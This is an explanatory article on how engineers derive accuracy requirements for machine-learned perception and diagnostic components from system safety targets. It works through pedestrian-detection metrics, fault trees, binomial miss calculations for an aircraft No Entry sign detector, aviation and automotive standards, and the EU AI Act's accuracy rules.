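# Setting accuracy requirements for AI components from system safety

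## Why a benchmark score does not show that a system is safe

Many machines that can hurt people now contain parts that engineers trained on examples instead of programming by hand. A car may have a pedestrian detector trained on labelled street images, and a hospital may use a classifier trained on labelled scans. These parts always make some errors. An accuracy requirement is a stated limit on the type, size or rate of those errors. To set one from system safety, engineers start with how much harm people will tolerate from the whole system and work backwards to the errors that one part can be allowed to make.

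*Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues, reports that developers of self-driving cars mostly aim for the highest accuracy they can get, or let experts set accuracy targets from experience, and then apply the same targets on every kind of road. The usual measures of accuracy do not show whether the resulting system is safe.

### Learned components and their scores

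A learned component is a trained model together with the processing around it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) draws the boundary this way for an aircraft system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi. A neural network checks each image for a sign, and a further step combines twelve of these results and confirms a sign only if enough are positive. The pilot depends on the confirmed result, so the requirement has to cover both steps. Where the boundary is drawn also affects scores. *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, compared sixteen older detectors and found that performance on cropped image windows correlated only weakly with performance on full images, and that the ranking of the methods changed substantially.

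ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification for AI in road vehicles, describes an AI model as producing its results "without being completely defined by human knowledge" (quoted in Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *What's Really Different with AI?*). Nobody wrote down the rule the model follows, so nobody can check it line by line. Instead, people test the component on a fixed set of images or cases with known answers and count the errors. A miss (false negative) is a real object or case that the component fails to report. A false alarm (false positive) is a report of something that is not there.

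Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all answers that are right. It misleads when one answer is rare: if one patient in a hundred is ill, a classifier that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. Two other scores avoid this:

recall = found / (found + missed)

precision = found / (found + false alarms)

In medicine, recall is called sensitivity. Measuring it for a detector that draws boxes around objects also requires a rule for when an object counts as found. Dollár and colleagues require the drawn box and the true box to overlap by more than half of the area that the two cover together, and each box can match only once. The detector also gives every box a confidence value, and engineers choose the threshold below which they discard boxes. A lower threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms, so any recall figure is one point on a curve of recall against false alarms.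 TU Delft, which runs the EuroCity Persons benchmark, summarises the curve by averaging the miss rate at nine levels of false alarms per image. Average precision summarises a similar curve, of precision against recall, for one class of object. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of those values over all classes. The version defined on NeuroBench's *COCO mAP* page also averages over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

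All of these scores are based on counts that weight every miss of a given class equally. *EPSM* (2025) criticizes them for ignoring an object's type and speed. In a street scene from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), the detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarm, for a recall of 56% and a precision of 100%. One of the four misses is a cyclist whom the car could hit. If the detector had found the cyclist and missed a harmless distant car instead, both figures would be the same.

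Averaging can also hide failures on whole classes. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) tests detectors for a device that warns visually impaired pedestrians of obstacles. People and cars make up 36.2% of its test objects, so a model can reach a high overall recall while missing every fire hydrant. A false alarm from this device causes a needless vibration, whereas a miss lets the user walk into an obstacle. Yet mAP penalizes a roughly placed box that would have worked as a warning.

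### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 9,000 are far away on the pavement and 1,000 are close ahead in the car's path. Two detectors each miss 100 of the 10,000.

| | Misses among 9,000 distant people | Misses among 1,000 people close ahead | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Detector B | 0 | 100 | 99% |

Detector B misses one in ten of the people the car is about to reach, while Detector A misses none. The two look equally good if you see only the last column.

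Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car matters more than missing one in a distant crowd. They count pedestrians ahead as close if they are within 22 metres, which is the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h on a slippery road, allowing for 0.4 seconds of processing time and some added distance. They also criticise the subset of images on which researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors, because it leaves out anyone who is less than 65% visible. In one of their examples, that includes a person standing right in front of the car. One detector in their comparison has an average miss rate of 8.7% on the usual subset and 32.6% on the heavily hidden pedestrians outside it.

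Real detectors resemble B in some respects. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), one detector misses 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones, and a person stepping out from between parked cars starts out largely hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found higher miss rates for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested a recent detector that found 16,101 people and missed 8,549, a recall of 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found only 5 of 22. With so few cases the true figure is very uncertain, but a reader could not detect a problem in fog from the pooled 65% alone. None of these studies measured injuries, but they show that misses cluster and that some of the clusters occur where a miss is likely to matter.

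Benchmark scores carry some information about safety. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of magnitude 0.699 between mAP and the collision rate of a simulated car, so mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate between detectors. A score that weighs errors by their consequences reached 0.925. But even a perfect correlation would only let us rank the detectors, not determine whether the best of them is good enough.

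### From error to injury

A component's error harms someone only if it changes what the system decides, the changed decision coincides with a dangerous situation, and neither the system nor anyone nearby recovers in time. For example, when a classifier misses a tumour, the patient comes to harm only if the doctor sends them home, the disease advances, and no later examination catches it soon enough.

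Many detection errors do not affect safety because they do not change the driving decision. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that scenes differing in many detections can lead to the same driving action, while one missed object can change it. If two obstacles each require hard braking, missing either one makes no difference, but missing both may. Other errors do not affect safety because the system has time to recover. Dollár and colleagues calculate that at 55 km/h, a person who appears 30 pixels tall in their camera is four seconds away, and one who appears 80 pixels tall is 1.5 seconds away. At 30 images a second, a detector that misses a person four seconds away gets about 75 more chances before that person is 1.5 seconds away.

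Written as probabilities for one use of the system, with the bar meaning "given", the chain is a product:

P(injury) = P(error) × P(changed decision | error) × P(dangerous situation | error and changed decision) × P(no recovery | all of these) × P(injury | all of these and no recovery)

This follows from the rules of probability and needs no assumption. On the test set above, the first factor is the same for detectors A and B, but the second is close to zero for A and close to one for B.

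The factors can come in any order, and there is a good reason to put the situation first. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, use three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error | situation) × P(crash | error and situation)

The first factor is exposure, meaning how often the system is in a situation where the error could cause harm. The middle factor is the error rate within those situations, and it is the one that changes when engineers swap one detector for another. A benchmark instead gives an average over whatever images its makers collected.

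Salay and colleagues analyze a car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. Its detector processes ten frames a second. Tracking software compensates for most of the detector's misses, because it drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row. In the worst case, the moving car then crashes after another half-second, or five frames, without braking. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in the 55 frames of the longest approach. On recorded data, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raises these rates to 6.7% and 11%. If misses in different frames are independent, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is then at most about 1 in 10,000.

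The accuracy requirement comes from running the same calculation backwards. Suppose the safety target is one such crash per million hours. Salay and colleagues assume an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each, which at 40 km/h makes 80 approaches an hour. At most one approach in 80 million may therefore end in a crash. If 14 misses always mean a crash, the formula gives a maximum miss rate of about 3.8% per frame, so the detector must find the car directly ahead in at least 96.2% of frames. On a road with a tenth as many approaches, the maximum miss rate would rise to about 4.6%. These figures assume that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues doubt for unusual-looking cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it.

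No single performance figure is therefore right for a detector in every situation. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) makes the required performance depend on both the driving situation and what must be perceived, since a big pothole matters for safety but slight roughness matters only for comfort. Singh and colleagues suggest that a detector needs high recall and high precision on a motorway but could manage with high recall alone in a pedestrian zone, presumably because a needless stop at walking pace endangers few people.

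### Units of error rates

An error rate means little without its unit. Benchmarks usually report errors per image or per labelled object, safety targets are often set per hour, and clinics think in terms of errors per patient. Converting one rate into another requires facts about the world that the component's test results do not contain.

The dataset of Dollár and colleagues has about 350,000 labelled boxes but only about 2,300 different pedestrians, or roughly 150 boxes each. A detector that finds 99% of the boxes misses about 3,500. The same per-box score could mean that it misses one or two boxes for each person, which a tracker would easily fill in, or that it misses every box for about 23 people.

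Small units also make risks look small. Multiplied by the exposure, the result of the stopped-car calculation is a crash probability of at most 2.2 in 10 million per frame. There are 36,000 frames in an hour, so the same bound allows about one crash in 125 hours of driving. (The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It puts a stopped car at every intersection, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the crowded scenes, for which Salay and colleagues had only 67 test frames.)

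Pai's airport example also involves several units. The target for losing the warning is one failure per thousand flight hours. The safety analysis allows missed signs to contribute 4 in 10,000 per flight, which Pai halves to 2 in 10,000 per sign because an average four-hour flight meets two signs. An airline with shorter flights and busier airports would need a different figure for the same component. In medicine, the number of missed cases depends on how common the disease is. A test with 99% sensitivity misses one ill patient per 10,000 people examined if 1% of them are ill, and ten if 10% are.

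Pai also explains why a test result from one place may not hold in another. A trained model that no longer learns is deterministic, so it always gives the same answer for the same image, right or wrong. Its failure probability is the total frequency of the inputs it gets wrong. If the mix of inputs changes, the failure rate changes too, even though the model is the same.

### Evidence for each link

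Nolte and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the safety requirements for the whole system but does not connect them to the model's performance. Engineers have to make that connection from several kinds of evidence. Traffic recordings can show how often a dangerous situation arises, and Salay and colleagues suggest using weather records to estimate how often rain and poor visibility occur. Testing the model on images from those situations gives its error rate in them. Engineers can find out which errors lead to a crash by injecting errors into a simulated drive and counting the collisions or, for a simple enough controller, by proving how large an error it tolerates. Clinical studies can show what happens to patients after a wrong result. Accident records help estimate the chance that a crash injures someone. With enough hours of operation, engineers can also use these records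 to check the overall risk calculated by multiplying the estimates together.

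## Where the tolerable level of harm comes from

The stopped-car calculation assumed a safety target of one crash per million hours and derived a required recall of at least 96.2%. Allowing one crash per hundred thousand hours would lower the required recall, and the calculation does not show which target to choose.

People must decide how much harm to accept from a machine. Aviation regulators have published a maximum acceptable probability for each class of harm. In other fields, engineers mostly start from a general principle for judging risk, or from the record of the people whose work the machine takes over.

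### Severity classes in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the best-known figures in its guidance for "transport category" airplanes, which are mainly airliners. In the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each class of failure has a highest average probability per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Effect on the people on board | Highest probability per flight hour |
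|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Engineers work out the worst credible effect of a failure, find its class and look up the limit for that class. In Pai's airport example, losing the No Entry sign warning counts as minor because the pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the target is one failure per thousand flight hours. If the aircraft relied on the detector alone, the failure would probably move up at least one class, and the limit for the same neural network would be at least a hundred times stricter.

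The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde. As the FAA recounts, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. All such faults together could therefore cause one accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical. The authority instead assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share:

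1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

So the limit depends on a rough accident rate, a rough percentage and a convenient round number. If the authority had assumed 1,000 possible failures, the limit for each would have been 1 in 10 billion.

The limit is also less strict than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million hours. A catastrophic failure exactly at its limit would happen an average of 0.09 times over the life of the fleet, but a hundred different failures, each at the limit, would together happen an average of nine times. The FAA stresses that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it attributes much of that safety to other rules. Under one of these rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe,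 however improbable it is. If a missed detection counts as a failure, a component that could destroy the aircraft with a single error would break this rule at any level of accuracy.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the same number to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas.

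### Risk principles for cars

ISO 26262, the standard for failures of a car's electrical and electronic systems, also grades each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. The grades run from D, the strictest, down to A, followed by "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The grade mainly determines how rigorously engineers must develop a part. It doesn't limit how often a working detector may miss a pedestrian, because a detector can miss someone when nothing has broken.

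A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Its perception module wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the feature becomes available where it should not be. This hazard gets only a QM grade under ISO 26262, but it needs more work under ISO 21448 because it could injure someone and drivers cannot always control it. The developers must estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion.

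ISO 21448 does not fix that criterion. Developers justify one from principles such as these:

- ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"): keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good", also known as GAME, "globally at least equivalent"): a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- MEM ("minimal endogenous mortality"): a new system may add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die.
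- Positive risk balance: the harm that the system prevents must outweigh the harm that it newly causes.

Of the four, MEM leads most directly to a number. European railway engineers usually put the lowest natural death rate at 2 per 10,000 people a year and allow one technical system a twentieth of that, or 1 per 100,000. For someone who rides in automated cars for 500 hours a year, that limit is one death per 50 million hours. A target of one crash per million hours would meet it only if no more than one crash in 50 killed the rider.

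ALARP sets no fixed number for tolerable risk. As better detectors become affordable, the error rate a developer can defend falls, even if a higher rate was accepted before. GAMAB and positive risk balance need risk figures for whatever the system replaces. Abbaspour and colleagues write that the principles together keep the risk no higher than that of a competent human driver or an existing system. That describes GAMAB fairly, but neither ALARP nor MEM involves a comparison with a driver.

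### No worse than a human

For a self-driving car, the existing system is mostly human drivers. Nolte and colleagues start their worked example by requiring the car's net risk to be lower than that of human drivers in comparable conditions. Checking this requires a human crash rate, such as the one for German motorways. The conditions must be comparable because a car that drives only on motorways in good weather should have a lower crash rate than the average driver on all roads, even if it drives no better.

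A requirement based on human performance must also specify which humans to compare against. If one driver in ten crashes five times as often as each of the other nine, and all drive equally far, the average crash rate is 1.4 times that of the nine. A self-driving car that matched this average would crash 40% more often than most drivers, although replacing every driver with it would leave the total number of crashes unchanged. A regulator looking at total deaths might accept this car, but a careful driver would have good reason not to use it.

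In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) raise the same question for a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They argue that the comparison should depend on the system's role. If the system replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it only adds to what a general practitioner notices in everyone else, a lower level of performance may be enough. There may also be reasons to demand better than human performance, such as patients finding it harder to contest a machine's decision.

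Engineers can also compare the component alone with a human. Hu and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image, such as added blur, does not affect a human's answer, it should not affect the component's answer either. They ran recognition experiments with about 2,000 people to find out how much change human vision tolerates. Engineers can test a component against this rule without crash statistics, but the rule does not determine how many errors the car can tolerate. Human drivers also slow down when they cannot see well, so a car whose component sees as well as a person may still be more dangerous if the car does not slow down too.

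### Standards that require a derivation without a method

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, requires developers to derive a learned component's requirements from those of the car. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate this, as a proof of concept, with a module that decides whether the car is on a permitted road. They require the module, among other things, to be right at least 99% of the time and to give no more than one false answer per ten hours, but they do not calculate these figures from a level of harm.

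The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Another of their requirements is that the module compute its confidence at least five times a second, which makes 180,000 answers in ten hours. If every answer counts, 99% accuracy would permit 1,800 false answers in that time.

To catch such problems, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest measuring the risk in tests, comparing it with a target (for example, one undesired event per million kilometres), and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high. At 100 km/h, one false answer per ten hours means one per 1,000 kilometres. The car would then meet the target only if at most one false answer in a thousand led to an undesired event. Deriving an accuracy requirement from the target would require an estimate of the share of false answers that lead to undesired events, which they don't give.

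Nolte and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They start from "lower risk than human drivers" and arrive at a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas. This requirement helps whoever collects the data, but it does not limit the miss rate. They deliberately leave out risk figures because they want to show how the steps connect, and they call for more research on breaking down system-level safety measures into measures for the component.

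EASA has gone further towards a method. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) asks developers to choose performance measures that support a cautious estimate of the probability of each type of failure. It also asks them to add a margin for the gap between performance on development data and performance on new data, and then to work out how later processing changes the result. EASA outlines nine steps for this. The fourth, which is central to the derivation, is to identify how the performance measures translate into a failure probability, but the outline contains no formula for it. In a footnote, EASA says that relating the two is "challenging" and needs further investigation. Pai finds that the available guidance does not explain which measures to use or what values would be acceptable. There is also an older dispute about whether software has a failure probability at all.

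For now, EASA accepts no learned components at the two strictest levels of development assurance, which normally apply to functions whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous. This excludes learned components from most of the functions with the lowest probabilities in the table.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that these will also limit how critical an AI system may be at first, and will rule out continuous learning in safety-related systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) also consulted, until 12 August 2026, on a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to operations without a human present. In a paper for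 a conference that September, EASA (2026) stated that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". A learned component must therefore meet the targets that already apply to conventional equipment, but a way to derive error rates from those targets is still missing.

### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

EASA drew up its 2025 proposal in response to the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". High-risk systems include many safety components and medical devices, as well as systems used in areas such as education and employment.

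The AI Act does not set a numerical accuracy requirement. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert et al., 2026), the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. The European Commission has explained that accuracy here means how well a system performs its task, not just the share of right answers. Companies must name and justify the accuracy measures they use, and report the expected accuracy overall and for the specific people or groups on whom they intend the system to be used.

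European standards are supposed to fill in the details of the Act. Following them is voluntary, but companies that do so are presumed to comply with the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still "under drafting" on 10 January 2026. They expect it to cover how to select, measure and document performance, but not what level of performance is sufficient.

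Frohnapfel and colleagues report that the standards for high-risk systems, originally due in 2025, had been delayed until mid-2026 at the earliest. Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, depending on the system. The Commission later proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards were late. Lawmakers had not settled the amendments when Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, so the dates in the original Act may change.

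### Four value choices

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no standard could settle what is appropriate by technical means alone. In their view, anyone who evaluates a model makes four choices that involve values: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to take the measurements, and where to set the threshold.

The choice of measure comes first because plain accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a needless referral the same weight. A developer can weight misses more heavily, but this assumes that a patient's death can be traded against a clinic's time, an assumption some ethicists reject.

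Combining several measures hides the rate of exchange. The F-score, for example, merges precision and recall into one number, and a parameter called β sets how much recall counts:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Suppose a group of patients has 100 melanomas among them. One system refers 300 patients and finds 96 of the melanomas, while another refers 200 patients and finds 80. With β = 1, the second system has the higher Fβ score, 0.53 to 0.48. With β = 2, the first does, 0.69 to 0.67. The first system finds 16 more melanomas but makes 84 more needless referrals, or about five for each extra melanoma. People can argue about whether that trade-off is acceptable, but they could hardly guess it from the value of β. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues lean towards reporting the measures separately, although the developer must then set a threshold for each.

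Measurement involves value judgments because the test data determine whether errors that affect a particular group show up. A test set may match the population by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, and still include very few Black women. The score would then be a poor measure of how well the system works for them.

The last choice, the threshold, depends on the other three. If a system finds 95 of 100 melanomas in a test, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 89%. If the required recall is 92%, the system passes when judged by the measured 95% but fails when judged by the more cautious 89%. The developer must also decide whether the system has to pass for every group of patients or only overall.

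Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. They want developers to make the four choices deliberately and document them, so that auditors and regulators can examine them.

There is still a good case for fixed numbers. A developer who is free to pick the measure, the test data and the threshold can pick them after seeing the results. A published number prevents some of this, holds competitors to the same level, and gives engineers a total they can divide among components. The objection of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues is convincing against a single accuracy figure for all high-risk systems, but much weaker against a fixed limit on harm within one type of product. Airliners have had such a limit for decades, and under it the accuracy a component needs can differ from one design to the next. The limit is still a value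 choice, but an authority makes it once, in public, before anyone has test results that they want to pass.

### Who bears the remaining harm

A limit on total harm doesn't restrict who suffers it. Suppose that human-driven cars in a city kill 60 occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and that automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. The risk balance would be positive because total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but 10 more pedestrians would die each year, and pedestrians get nothing from the rides. A limit on the risk to each person, as in MEM, could protect pedestrians if engineers calculate their risk separately. In its aviation guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider ground crew as well as the people on board.

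Two models with the same overall accuracy can fail different individuals, so measuring accuracy for groups is not enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the AI Act's duty to report accuracy for specific persons should cover these differences. They propose that developers train several models of similar accuracy and record how often the models disagree about each person. If half of the models classify a patient as ill and half as healthy, the patient's result depends on which model the developer released. A doctor who knows this can order another test.

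## Theory: dividing a failure budget down to a single image

EASA's outline doesn't specify how to translate a performance measure into a probability of failure. For a simple enough system, probability theory can provide a way. Pai uses it for the airport system that warns pilots of No Entry signs, deriving a miss rate for a single image from a target for the whole system. Dividing a target among components is standard practice in aviation. Going from a component to its images is newer and relies on an assumption that video from a moving aircraft does not satisfy.

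### Fault trees

Engineers usually divide a safety target using a fault tree, a diagram with the harmful event at the top. Below it are the failures that could cause the event, then the causes of those failures, and so on down to individual parts. Junctions called gates show whether any one cause is enough (an OR gate) or all of them have to occur (an AND gate).

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), if A and B are independent

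The first line always holds, and its two sides are almost equal when the failures are rare and unrelated. The second line holds only if one failure does not change the probability of the other.

With these rules, engineers can check whether a proposed division of the target works. Suppose a warning is allowed to fail in 10 of 10,000 uses, and it fails if the camera, the detector or the display fails. The engineers could allow 1 failure for the camera, 1 for the display and 8 for the detector. Each of these shares is a failure budget. Any other division with the same total would also meet the target, so the tree does not determine which one to choose. It makes sense to give the largest budget to the part that is hardest to improve, which will often be the learned component.

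The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, meaning that it comes on when there is no sign or fails to come on at a real one. The possible causes include random hardware faults, a malfunction of the unit that displays the alert, and wrong results from the learned component. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an earlier version of the same system. According to Pai, its tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai corrects this, because the alert can be missing when all the equipment is working but the network has not recognized the sign.

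Pai keeps the budgets from the earlier analysis. Missed signs may account for a tenth of the failures allowed by the target for the whole warning, or 2 in every 10,000 taxi operations past a sign.

### From the budget to a miss rate per image

The aircraft may taxi at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves the component 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to find a sign, which is enough for 12 images at ten images a second.

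The component confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order, so the system misses a sign when the network misses it in seven or more. Suppose the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, and the misses are independent. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

P(missed sign) = sum over m = 7, 8, ..., 12 of C(12, m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(12 − m)

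Here p^m is the chance that m particular images are misses, and (1 − p)^(12 − m) is the chance that the others are detections. C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose which m images are the misses, which is 792 for seven misses. With p = 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.0000001 × 0.59, or about 4.7 in 100,000, and the terms for eight or more add about 0.3 in 100,000.

The total is 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the budget. A miss rate of about 0.124 would use up the whole budget. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so the network must find the sign in at least 90% of test images. The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 leaves room for the network to do somewhat worse in use than in tests. Pai also uses this gap to calculate how many test images the developers need.

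If the assumptions hold, a network that misses one image in ten is therefore good enough for a component that finds 99.995% of signs. Repeated images of each sign make this possible, but they help much less as the network gets worse. Doubling the miss rate from 10% to 20% raises the share of missed signs almost eighty-fold, to about 4 in 1,000.

By Pai's account, Dmitriev and colleagues set a looser requirement in 2024, allowing a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image, with five detections enough to confirm a sign. They used the Poisson distribution, which is normally an approximation for rare events, although they acknowledged that the binomial distribution is more precise. With their figures, Pai's formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the budget. Meeting the budget with five detections requires a miss rate of no more than about 0.17. Raising the rate from 0.17 to 0.19 roughly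 doubles the share of missed signs because it takes eight misses to lose a sign under this rule, so the share grows with roughly the eighth power of p.

Requiring fewer detections always makes the recall requirement easier to meet. If a single detection were enough, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images. But requiring fewer detections also produces more false warnings. If the network raises a false alarm in 1% of images without a sign, independently for each image, a rule that needs one detection gives a false warning in 11% of 12-image sequences, compared with fewer than one in a billion for a rule that needs six.

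Pai does not calculate this side of the trade-off. The derivation covers only cases where a No Entry sign is present, and it assumes that nothing else in the scene resembles one. Pai admits that leaving out false alarms and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic. The derivation also assumes a working camera and uncorrupted images, so camera failures and image corruption need their own budgets.

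### Misses that come together

The binomial formula assumes that missing the sign in one image doesn't change the chance of missing it in another. But the 12 images show the same sign within about a second, while the camera moves only 19 metres. If snow covers part of the sign or the sun is low behind it, the problem will probably affect all 12. Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors.

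In *CoDANN II*, a study with the avionics company Daedalean, EASA considers whether an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely. Sometimes the error is so specific to the image that changing a single pixel might correct it, and an error on the next image is no more likely than usual. In other cases the whole scene is hard for the network, perhaps because the training data contained few scenes like it, and the network will probably get the next image wrong too. An average error rate over all operating conditions can hide these hard cases, so the study recommends measuring errors separately for different parts of those conditions.

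The number of missed signs depends heavily on how the misses are spread. Each network in the table misses the sign in 10% of images, so each has the required recall of 90%.

| How the misses occur | Signs the system misses | Compared with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 5 in 100,000 | One quarter |
| In groups of three successive images | 37 in 10,000 | 18.5 times |
| Mostly on 1% of the signs | About 1 in 100 | 50 times |
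| In all 12 images together | 1 in 10 | 500 times |

In the second row, the network finds or misses each group of three images as a whole, so the 12 images give only four independent chances. In the third row, 1% of the signs are difficult, and the network misses them in 90% of their images. Its miss rate on the other signs is about 9.2%, which keeps the average at 10%. The system almost never confirms the difficult signs, but it almost always confirms the others.

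A network with higher recall per image can even cause the system to miss more signs. If a network never recognizes 1% of signs but finds the others in every image, its recall is 99%, and the system misses 50 times as many signs as the budget allows. Another network might miss every sign in the first six images, when the sign is small and far away, and find it in the last six. Its recall is 50%, but the system confirms every sign.

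The budget therefore mainly limits how many signs the network misses persistently. If there are more than 2 signs in 10,000 that the network almost never recognizes, the system will exceed its budget however well the network does on the rest. The stopped-car calculation has the same problem because it also assumes independent misses.

### Setting a requirement and checking it

Pai accepts that the images are not independent. The network always gives the same answer to the same image, so a run of similar images tends to produce a run of similar answers. Pai argues that the binomial model serves only to specify the requirements. To verify them, engineers must test the component on realistic, correlated sequences of images and check every requirement, including both the recall of 90% and the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

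This defence works only if the engineers verify the rate of missed signs. A test of recall on single images would pass all four networks in the table, although three of them exceed the budget. A large enough test that counts missed signs would fail those three. Once engineers have that count, the recall figure adds little evidence that the component meets its budget. It is more useful earlier, as a target for developers who are still training the network and have not yet built the rest of the component.

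Pai also argues that the requirements represent a tolerable worst case, meaning that a network that meets them should do at least as well as the random model. The argument is that random errors lie between a perfect network and one that is consistently wrong. The recall requirement alone does not guarantee this, because real errors lie between the same two extremes, and the table shows that they can do far more damage than random errors with the same average rate.

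One of the derived requirements does limit misses within a sequence. Pai takes the expected number of misses in 12 images, adds one standard deviation and divides by 12, which gives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 18.7%. This would be too strict as a limit on each sequence. Even if misses were independent and occurred at the permitted rate of 10%, about 11% of sequences would exceed the limit by containing three or more, and the system would still confirm nearly all of the signs in those sequences. If the ratio were applied to the average instead, it would be weaker than the 10% requirement. Under either reading, it would still be necessary to count the signs that the system fails to confirm.

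### Whether software can have a failure probability

Pai's fault tree includes a failure probability for software. Aviation engineers normally assign such probabilities to hardware, which can break at random, but not to software. A program with a bug gives the same wrong result whenever it receives the same input in the same state, so there is no obvious equivalent of a part wearing out. According to Pai, the main standards for aviation software intentionally avoid failure probabilities. Instead, they require developers to look for and correct mistakes more rigorously when a failure would have worse effects. "Development assurance levels" express how much rigour a function needs. Level A is the strictest, and level D is for functions whose failure has minor effects.

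This approach assumes that developers can find mistakes and remove them. But developers of a learned component know at release that it will keep making errors, and they often cannot trace an error to anything they could correct.

Pai's case for a probability starts from the inputs. The network is deterministic, but nobody controls which images x it will receive, so its failure probability is the total frequency of those it gets wrong:

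P(failure) = sum over all x of P(x) × (1 if the network is wrong about x, otherwise 0)

Pai proves that, for a yes-or-no classifier, this is what machine-learning researchers call the generalization error, the average error rate on the inputs the network will receive in use. Developers estimate it by counting errors on a representative test set, so they can put a measurable quantity into the fault tree.

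The same formula would give ordinary software a failure probability, since its inputs vary too. The difference is mostly practical, because developers of critical conventional software remove the bugs they find, and the remaining failures are usually too rare to count. A network with a miss rate of 10% makes about 100 errors on 1,000 test images, so its miss rate is easy to estimate. It would be odd to ignore the best evidence available about the component because the standards were written for programs without such errors.

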